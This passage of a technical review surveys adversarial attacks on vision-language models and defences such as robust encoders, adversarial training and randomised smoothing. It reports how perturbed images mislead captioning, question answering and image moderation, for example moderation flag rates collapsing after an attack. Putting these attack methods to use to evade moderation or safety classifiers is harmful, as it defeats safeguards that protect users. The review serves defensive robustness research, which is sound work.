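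O-Attack also affected tasks other than captioning. The six models' average accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. In a test of image moderation, GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it. More reasoning was not a reliable defence, since it can't restore information the encoder failed to pass on. On the captioning test, O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

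Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) describe another limit on transfer in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* Encoders can focus on different parts of the same picture, so an attack may use up its allowed changes on areas that matter little to the target. Their method, VISTA, covers parts of a picture, observes how a model's answers change, and concentrates the alteration on the parts that matter most. Its highest success rate across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 93% without querying them and 97% with queries. The reported signal-to-noise ratio was above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of less than about eight brightness steps per colour value.

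### Replacing the encoder

A developer can defend LLaVA by swapping its CLIP encoder for a robust one. LLaVA's projection and language model were trained on the original CLIP's vectors, and FARE suits the swap because it trains the new encoder to produce vectors close to those. Schlarmann and colleagues made the swap without retraining anything else. The table shows scores on unaltered pictures and under a strong white-box attack at 4/255. Captioning scores use the CIDEr metric on COCO, and question-answering scores come from VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures.

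| Encoder and training budget | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, answers | OpenFlamingo, captions | OpenFlamingo, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% | 79.7 / 1.1 | 48.5% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2% / 31.7% | 66.9 / 21.6 | 44.8% / 21.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7% / 23.0% | 79.1 / 19.5 | 47.0% / 17.2% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% | 74.1 / 22.8 | 46.1% / 21.0% |

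FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is better performance on unaltered pictures. Under attack, TeCoA trained at 4/255 answers questions slightly more accurately.

FARE does much better against attacks that try to force an exact sentence. The version trained at 4/255 stopped all 150 of these attacks at the same budget, and the version trained at 2/255 stopped all but three. Forcing a particular sentence is harder than spoiling a caption, so an encoder that prevents it can still be vulnerable to attacks that spoil captions.

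Swapping in a robust encoder harms some abilities more than others. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA's score falls by about 8% on VQAv2 but by about a quarter (from 37.1% to 27.6%) on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture. The fine strokes of letters may be among the details that a robust encoder learns to ignore. LLaVA also makes more mistakes about which objects are present, and its score on POPE, which tests for such errors, falls from 84.5 to 76.3.

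FARE also stops attacks computed on the original encoder. LLaVA with FARE scored 108.8 on the pictures altered to mislead OpenFlamingo, about as high as on ordinary pictures. But FARE's weights are public too, so an attacker who expects a developer to use them can compute the attack on FARE instead.

Huang and colleagues tested robust encoders against X-Transfer and found a similar limit. Their first pattern removed 13.4% of FARE's zero-shot accuracy and 6.6% of TeCoA's, even though it could change each colour value by up to 12/255, six times the amount allowed when these encoders were trained. A visible patch, which can change the pixels it covers by any amount, removed about 96% from both. A third pattern, limited in the total size of its changes rather than the change to each colour value, removed 58.3% from FARE and 27.0% from TeCoA.

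### Training the encoder adversarially from the start

FARE and TeCoA briefly fine-tune a pretrained encoder on ImageNet to make it more robust. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from scratch on DataComp-1B, a web dataset of about a billion image-text pairs. The training minimises CLIP's contrastive loss on attacked images.

This stage trains only the image encoder. The text encoder has already been trained on unaltered data and stays fixed. Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the usual computation, so Wang and colleagues started with small images and weak attacks. They used 112 by 112 pixel images with two PGD steps, then 224 by 224 with three, and finally 336 by 336 with four.

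ΔCLIP reached 74.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet without an attack and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The version of FARE trained at 4/255 reached 70.8% without an attack and 35.4% under attack, and TeCoA reached 74.9% and 42.5%, although both had trained on ImageNet pictures. The gap between ΔCLIP and FARE under attack was wider on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. ΔCLIP kept 42.9% accuracy on it and FARE 9.7%.

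The comparison is not entirely fair, because ΔCLIP is a larger model, takes larger pictures and was also trained on machine-written captions. Wang and colleagues say that it gains robustness with little or no loss of performance on unaltered pictures. That holds for ImageNet and caption search, but on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, ΔCLIP scored 46.1% and OpenAI's largest CLIP scored 77.5%. Adversarial training may not be the cause of this gap, since an undefended OpenCLIP model trained on another web dataset scored only 46.5%.

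For the second half of the defence, Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA on adversarial images while it learned to follow instructions. This made LLaVA more robust when it was built on ΔCLIP, but ruined it when it was built on the original CLIP. Ordinary pixel attacks on the finished system tended to form readable words in the image. Written text apparently could still mislead the model, even though small pixel changes had become less effective.

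### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that FARE and similar defences can't become much more robust because they have to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings. Suppose that photographs a and b differ so little that an attacker can turn either into the same picture x′. Then any encoder f_θ satisfies

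$$\lVert f_\theta(x')-f_0(a)\rVert+\lVert f_\theta(x')-f_0(b)\rVert\;\ge\;\lVert f_0(a)-f_0(b)\rVert$$

where f_0 is the original CLIP encoder. If CLIP gives a and b very different embeddings, f_θ cannot place x′ close to both. An encoder without this constraint could give all three pictures similar embeddings. But nobody has measured how often ordinary photographs come this close to each other, so the inequality shows that a conflict is possible without showing how much it matters.

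Malik and colleagues compared encoders inside LLaVA, retraining the projection and language model for encoders that do not imitate CLIP. The table shows average scores on two captioning and four question-answering datasets, first for unaltered pictures and then under attack at 8/255. The attack uses several correct captions or answers in turn, then repeats the search at higher numerical precision on the pictures where it failed.

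| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions (CIDEr) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5% / 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6% / 10.1% |
| FARE, 4/255 | ImageNet | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | Web image-text pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 / 34.4 | 45.8% / 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web image-text pairs | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |

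AdvXLCLIP-L scores higher than FARE on unaltered pictures and keeps 43% of its caption score under attack, compared with 15% for FARE. It also preserves the ability to read text better, scoring 39.0% on unaltered TextVQA pictures compared with FARE's 31.0%. The two encoders are the same size, so size does not explain these differences. A further round of training on ImageNet seems to do harm, since AdvXL-G scores lower than AdvXLCLIP-L in every column.

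These results strongly support adversarial training on web-scale pairs, but they don't isolate the effect of staying close to CLIP. FARE, which has this constraint, also differs from AdvXLCLIP-L in its loss and amount of training data. The ViT-B/16 classifier had no such constraint and was less robust than FARE. It is also smaller, but its result suggests that removing the constraint helps little without more varied data.

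Another of Malik and colleagues' experiments suggests that compatibility and robustness can coexist to some extent. They trained a single linear layer W to translate each robust encoder's output φ(x) into CLIP's embedding space, by minimising

$$1-\cos\big(f_0(x),\,W\varphi(x)\big)$$

They then classified pictures with CLIP's text embeddings while attacking the pictures at 1/255. The AdvXL encoders remained accurate and robust after the translation, while encoders trained only on ImageNet did much worse. The test correctly predicted which encoders would work well in LLaVA. It also shows that a robust encoder's embeddings can be translated into something close to CLIP's, at least for small attacks. A direct test of the constraint would train an encoder with FARE's loss on as many web pictures as AdvXLCLIP-L and compare the two.

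### Compatibility or protection

Adversarial training of the whole system adds a little more protection, but only with a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked pictures with the original CLIP encoder, its caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores under attack were zero. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy on questions about attacked pictures from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5, while the corresponding scores on unaltered pictures fell to 49.4% and 92.1. The training worked best when the encoder's weights stayed fixed, and updating them as well lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1.

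FARE is the easier choice for developers because it can replace CLIP in a finished system within minutes, and one robust encoder can serve several products. It is a reasonable defence against adversarial images computed on the original CLIP and against small targeted changes. However, Malik and colleagues found that with perturbations of 8/255, targeted attacks on LLaVA with FARE again mostly succeeded, whereas AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed them.

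Someone building a new system has less reason to accept FARE's weaker protection, because they have to train the projection and language model anyway. They can also skip web-scale adversarial training, because the adversarial encoders that Malik and colleagues used are public. Switching an existing system to one of these encoders would require another round of training and testing.

Developers who can do neither could add random noise to incoming pictures. Malik and colleagues found that this raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, even when the attacker averaged the attack over many noisy copies. They concede that it does not protect against an attacker who fully knows the defence. Customers of a commercial model can add noise to the pictures they submit, though only the provider can replace the model's encoder.

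## Why have these defences developed more slowly than those for image classifiers?

Researchers began defending CLIP years after they began defending image classifiers, and some of the gap remains. They have no common test for these defences, few defences protect the text input, and formal guarantees are rare. The gap has nearly closed for attacks that alter only the image, since the best adversarially trained CLIP model is about as accurate on attacked ImageNet pictures as the best ImageNet classifier. Adversarial training on web-scale data takes a lot of computation, which explains much of the earlier weakness. Researchers seem to have neglected text more because of what they chose to test than because it is technically difficult to defend.

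### A late start but a quick one

| | Image classifiers | CLIP and similar models |
|---|---|---|
| First attacks | 2013 | 2021 (written words), 2022 (image and text together) |
| PGD adversarial training | 2017 | 2022 (images), 2024 (images and text) |
| Guarantees from randomised smoothing | 2019 | 2023 |
| Shared attack suite and leaderboard | 2020 | None in common use |

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples four years before Mądry and colleagues published PGD adversarial training. For CLIP, the defence TeCoA appeared in the same year as Co-Attack, and MMCoA, which also protects the text input, followed two years later. By this measure, defences for CLIP developed faster, partly because researchers could reuse PGD and the min-max formulation from earlier work.

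The late start helps explain why these defences have no leaderboard. Image researchers took seven years to get one, and CLIP came out only in 2021. But the late start doesn't excuse the weak tests of many CLIP defences, since Carlini and colleagues had called for adaptive attacks in 2019, six years before TTC appeared.

### What a shared test adds

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, when more than 3,000 papers had appeared on the subject and it was often unclear which defences worked. Each model is tested against all four attacks in the AutoAttack suite at a fixed budget, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 defended models on the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024.

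The entry rules exclude many defences that only make attacks harder to compute. A model's gradients must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation loop while processing an image. Croce and colleagues make an exception for defences with provable guarantees. TTC would break two of these rules, because it adds random noise and runs PGD on suspicious images. R-TPT and CSR would not qualify either, because they also run an optimisation while processing an image.

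AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the operators of RobustBench also accept results from adaptive attacks and list the best known estimate for each model, which can change the ranking. In Bunzel's data, MeanSparse Swin-L ranks first on ImageNet, with 62.12% under AutoAttack, but on the leaderboard it ranks third, with 58.92%, presumably because someone found a stronger attack.

Researchers still use RobustBench classifiers and AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Eleven of the classifiers were between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. For PMG-AFT, one of the CLIP defences, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack was 14 points, probably in large part because its developers used an unusually weak PGD attack,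 which a common protocol would have prevented.

Without such a protocol, results for CLIP defences depend heavily on who runs the test. TTC's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 23.56% in one comparison and close to zero in another. MMCoA, MAT and LEAF were tested on different data and against different attacks, so nobody can say which protects text best.

### ImageNet scores side by side

The most robust ImageNet classifier in RobustBench's table, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, is 78.62% accurate on unaltered pictures and 59.68% accurate under attack at 4/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 reached 29.22% under attack. The best model from before 2023 reached 47.60%, and one published in February 2023 reached 59.56%, so there has been almost no progress since then.

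The next table compares these classifiers with CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested at the same budget when they introduced ΔCLIP.

| Model | Training on ImageNet | Unaltered | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier, 2019 | Pictures and labels | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| Swin-L classifier, top of RobustBench | Pictures and labels | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| CLIP with FARE | Pictures only | 70.8% | 35.4% |
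| CLIP with TeCoA | Pictures and labels | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ΔCLIP | None | 74.8% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP's score matches the best classifier's, but the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues used two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 1,000 random images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, and the other two attacks could lower the score. So the table shows that the models are close, but not which is better.

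The models also had different tasks. The Swin-L learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories from labelled examples and can only choose among them. ΔCLIP had the harder task of matching pictures to category sentences without any training on ImageNet's labels. However, it learned from about a billion image-text pairs, and many web captions name the same kinds of objects. TeCoA and FARE fall in between because both are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet pictures, so their ImageNet scores don't measure performance on unfamiliar data.

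Averages over other datasets don't make the comparison fair either. Against attacks with a budget of 2/255, TRAG was 41.48% accurate on ImageNet, which it had trained on, and averaged 34.7% on 15 other datasets. Those datasets range from ten common objects to models of aircraft, so the difference reflects how hard they are as well as how new they were to TRAG. An ImageNet classifier can't be scored on aircraft models unless someone trains a new final layer for it. Many CLIP papers also test weaker attacks, with budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, so their results look better than they should beside a classifier's result at 4/255.

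### Guarantees against any small change

AutoAttack can show that a model fails, but a model that survives it may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness, credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method, which they published in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often:

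$$h(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(F(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here F is the original classifier, n is the noise and σ sets its strength. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no change δ to the picture can alter the answer as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The length on the left is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that σ is 0.25 and that the answer is "dog" for 99% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the guarantee holds up to a length of 0.58.

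A guarantee up to a length of 0.5 covers only very small changes when they are spread across the whole image. It covers a change of 127 brightness steps to a single colour value, but only a third of a step per value if the attacker changes all 150,528 values in a CLIP image equally. Changing each value by two steps (2/255) gives a length of about 3.0.

CLIP can use this method because zero-shot classification is still classification once the user has written the category sentences. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that smoothing alone raised CLIP's average accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 from 4.0% to 24.7%, though the smoothed model was still vulnerable to attacks of length 1.0. CLIP was not trained on noisy pictures, so the paper's own method uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before CLIP classifies the picture. The method's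 guaranteed accuracy was higher than TeCoA's measured accuracy against the tested attacks, and unlike TeCoA's result, it cannot fall when someone finds a better attack.

Users' freedom to write new sentences does add work, because each new set creates a new classifier that needs its own guarantee. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) treats a classifier with a new prompt as a slightly altered version of one that already has a guarantee. It also reuses stored results, which makes the calculation for a new prompt about a hundred times faster. CLIP's separate encoders suit this approach because the embedding of a noisy picture doesn't depend on the sentences.

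Both methods guarantee an answer only against changes to the picture. They promise nothing if someone rewords the text.

### No fixed set of labels

Unlike the defender of an image classifier, CLIP's defender does not know every answer the model can give. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diversifying Counterattacks* that this is why older defences transfer poorly. Most of these defences, they say, assume supervised training on one kind of input, while CLIP compares embeddings and has no such supervision when it classifies a picture. Their example is Hedge Defense, which alters an incoming picture to raise the loss for all classes together and assumes labelled data or an adversarially trained classifier. Their argument is plausible, but it is an opinion about a whole field, supported mainly by examples.

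Some measurements support this. Zhou and colleagues used MMCoA to fine-tune CLIP on CIFAR-10's images and category names, and the model was still 84.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 when they attacked both image and text. When they trained it on ImageNet instead, its accuracy under the same kind of attack averaged 21.9% across 14 other datasets. CIFAR-10 is easier than most of those datasets, so unfamiliar categories account for only part of the difference.

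However, ΔCLIP became robust without a fixed set of labels. The next table gives averages calculated from Wang and colleagues' results on nine datasets outside ImageNet, along with their results for car models.

| Model | Nine datasets, unaltered | Nine datasets, attacked at 4/255 | Stanford Cars, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 72.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 47.8% | 23.3% | 8.5% |
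| CLIP with FARE | 56.6% | 23.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 73.0% | 56.3% | 88.0% |

ΔCLIP identified 88% of the attacked cars correctly, although fine-tuned CLIP models had seemed unable to tell similar categories apart under attack. ΔCLIP is a larger model and takes larger images, so its training data may not be the only reason for the improvement. Its accuracy on attacked satellite images was only 5.0%. Still, the car result suggests that ImageNet was too narrow a training set for the earlier defences. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the weakness of TeCoA and FARE to overfitting.

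The amount of training data matters too. When Zhou and colleagues trained MMCoA on one image per ImageNet category, it averaged 4.87% accuracy under joint attack across 15 datasets, barely above undefended CLIP's 4.64%.

Defences for image classifiers with fixed labels also benefit from more data. RobustBench lists several CIFAR-10 models that use the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. One from 2020 reached 57.14% accuracy under attack without extra data, and a version from the same paper reached 65.87% with it. A 2023 model also trained on generated images reached 70.69%. The lack of fixed labels makes CLIP harder to defend mainly because the defender needs data that covers many more kinds of images.

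### Small text changes and multiple captions

RobustBench could compare 186 models because researchers agreed on a few limits for changes to pixels. These limits are conventions, and a change of 8/255 has no special significance for human vision. But everyone can measure it in the same way, and it rarely alters what a picture shows.

Text has no limit on changes that is as safe as the limits used for images, since replacing one word can make a caption false. Defences also measure text changes differently. MMCoA and MAT count replaced tokens, while LEAF counts changed characters.

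This problem makes text defences hard to compare, but it is a weak explanation for why so few exist. Most joint attacks since Co-Attack have changed at most one word, so defenders had an imperfect convention they could use. Language researchers had faced the same problem before CLIP existed and still built attacks such as BERT-Attack.

Waseda and colleagues suggest that datasets with one caption per picture pose a further difficulty. They cover the true range of pairs poorly, because a picture can have many correct captions and a caption can fit many pictures. Earlier work on image classifiers showed that extra training pictures help if they bring the training set closer to the true range of pictures, but that theory assumes each picture has one correct label.

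Their experiments support this only in part. Extra captions made CLIP more robust, but their controlled test suggests this was mostly because there was more data. Adding new pictures and new captions together worked no better than adding captions alone. Multiple captions therefore limit how robust a model becomes with a given dataset, but they did not prevent anyone from building a defence.

### What would it cost to repeat CLIP's training with attacks?

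A training step runs each image forward through the encoder and then backward to compute gradients. PGD with k steps adds about k more forward and backward passes. For a dataset of N pairs and E passes through the data, the image encoder therefore performs about

$$N\times E\times(k+1)$$

forward and backward passes. OpenAI's dataset had 400 million pairs, so one pass through it with ten-step PGD needs 4.4 billion of them instead of 400 million. Radford and colleagues went through the data 32 times. Repeating all of that would take about 141 billion passes, compared with 12.8 billion for ordinary training.

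This makes adversarial training eleven times as much work, which is slightly too high. An ordinary step has three parts of roughly equal cost: the forward pass, the gradients passed back through the layers, and the gradients for the weights. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients, so a better estimate of the ratio is

$$1+\tfrac{2}{3}k,$$

or 7.7 for ten steps and 2.3 for two. The text encoder's share of the work lowers the ratio further, because an attack on the image leaves the text embeddings unchanged. For ten steps, the estimate roughly fits MAT's timings, in which fine-tuning with image attacks took about nine times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

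The computation required also limits work on image classifiers, as *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) points out, but their datasets are much smaller. Even 300 passes through ImageNet would process only 384 million images, a thirty-third of the 12.8 billion that OpenAI processed to train CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet takes even less computation. FARE needed about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training, which explains why nearly every defender chose fine-tuning.

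Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the longer route by doing most of ΔCLIP's training on small images with few PGD steps. The last column of the table converts the training computation to its equivalent for images of 224 by 224 pixels, assuming that computation grows in proportion to the number of patches.

| Picture size | PGD steps | Images processed | Passes | Equivalent passes at 224 pixels |
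|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 2 | 5.12 billion | 15.4 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 224 pixels | 3 | 0.51 billion | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 336 pixels | 4 | 0.13 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Total | | 5.76 billion | 18.0 billion | 7.3 billion |

The total of 7.3 billion passes is about a nineteenth of the 141 billion for the direct approach, and less than the 12.8 billion for CLIP's ordinary training. This comparison makes ΔCLIP look somewhat more efficient than it is, because each pass through its larger encoder takes more compute. It also omits the training of the text encoder.

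Wang and colleagues' hardware gives a second estimate of the computation needed. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512, which contains 256 of Google's AI chips, for a total of roughly 43,000 chip-hours. Radford and colleagues trained their largest vision transformer for 12 days on 256 V100 graphics processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours. A TPU v4 is roughly twice as fast as a V100, so the two runs probably needed similar amounts of computation.

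Few university groups can afford a run of that size, so cost is a good explanation for why CLIP's image defences relied on fine-tuning and stayed weak on unfamiliar data until 2025. It is a much weaker explanation for the slow progress on text defences. Wang and colleagues left text attacks for future work, even though short captions take far less computation than pictures. MAT with simple random word edits took only about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and worked almost as well as the full method.

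### Compatibility and the habit of testing classification

Encoders such as FARE may be less robust because they must work in systems that already contain CLIP, but Malik and colleagues' comparison did not separate the effect of this compatibility from that of training data. At most, compatibility explains why some developers accept weaker protection. It can't explain the shortage of text defences, since LEAF protects CLIP's text encoder and keeps it compatible with the original.

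Researchers tend to test defences for CLIP on image classification. Of the 16 defences Fu and Zhang listed in January 2026, MMCoA was the only one they listed as addressing joint attacks on image and text, and the only one that trains CLIP's text encoder specifically to resist altered text. They left out MAT and LEAF, so their list understates the work on text, but the imbalance is large even with those two included. Their own comparison covers seven models on nine classification datasets under a single image attack. They conclude that the field still needs better protection against joint attacks.

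Attributing the imbalance to habit partly restates it, so the habit itself needs explaining. One reason is that ImageNet, PGD and AutoAttack were ready to use for classification, and a paper with a higher score on a familiar test is easier to write and to judge. No survey of researchers' motives exists to confirm this. But when Waseda and colleagues trained CLIP on altered captions, it resisted joint attacks clearly better than after image-only training. Such a direct first attempt would probably have failed if text defences had been technically infeasible.

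### Was it sensible to defend images first?

An attacker who can change the image hardly needs to change the text too. Zhou and colleagues measured this on several datasets, with an image perturbation budget of 1/255 and one replaced token. The table gives accuracy under attack. TeCoA was fine-tuned on each dataset before the test.

| Dataset | CLIP, image attack | CLIP, joint attack | TeCoA, image attack | TeCoA, joint attack |
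|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 60.7% | 44.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.9% | 2.2% | 49.0% | 19.8% |

Against undefended CLIP, attacking the image and text together is barely more effective than attacking the image alone, so protecting the text first would have achieved little. Most attackers also control only the image. Defending images first was therefore reasonable, and researchers did not necessarily overlook text.

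That choice became harder to justify once image defences worked. With TeCoA, the altered word lowers accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 49.0% to 19.8%. The loss is much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. Someone who sorts pictures into a few fixed categories may still not need a text defence, but a search company that accepts captions from strangers has good reason to want one.

There are now plenty of methods for protecting CLIP's image input. Fu and Zhang list 15 defences for CLIP that deal mainly with altered images, while the 29 defended ImageNet models in RobustBench's table come from 13 papers. These counts don't measure the size of the two fields, because the leaderboard contains only a small part of the research on classifiers.

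### Image classifiers are not secure either

RobustBench's best ImageNet model gets four out of ten pictures wrong under attack at 4/255, and that figure has hardly changed since early 2023. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best model is only 42.66% accurate under attack at 8/255. Defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that defended ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models of the same architecture.

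Even these scores apply only to one kind of attack. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, a test of 16 defended classifiers against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most harmful attack, the classifiers did worse than random guessing. A CLIP defence that works against small pixel changes but fails against handwritten notes has much the same limitation.

Researchers working on image classifiers also went through a period of overconfident claims. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on disrupting the attacker's gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined test-time defences and found that none significantly improved on ordinary adversarial training, and that some weakened the model they were supposed to protect.

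Many papers on test-time defences for CLIP still measured robustness with attacks on undefended CLIP, even though those results were available. But the correction came quickly. The defence TTC appeared in 2025, and by 2026 CLIP-MAD had broken six recent test-time defences.
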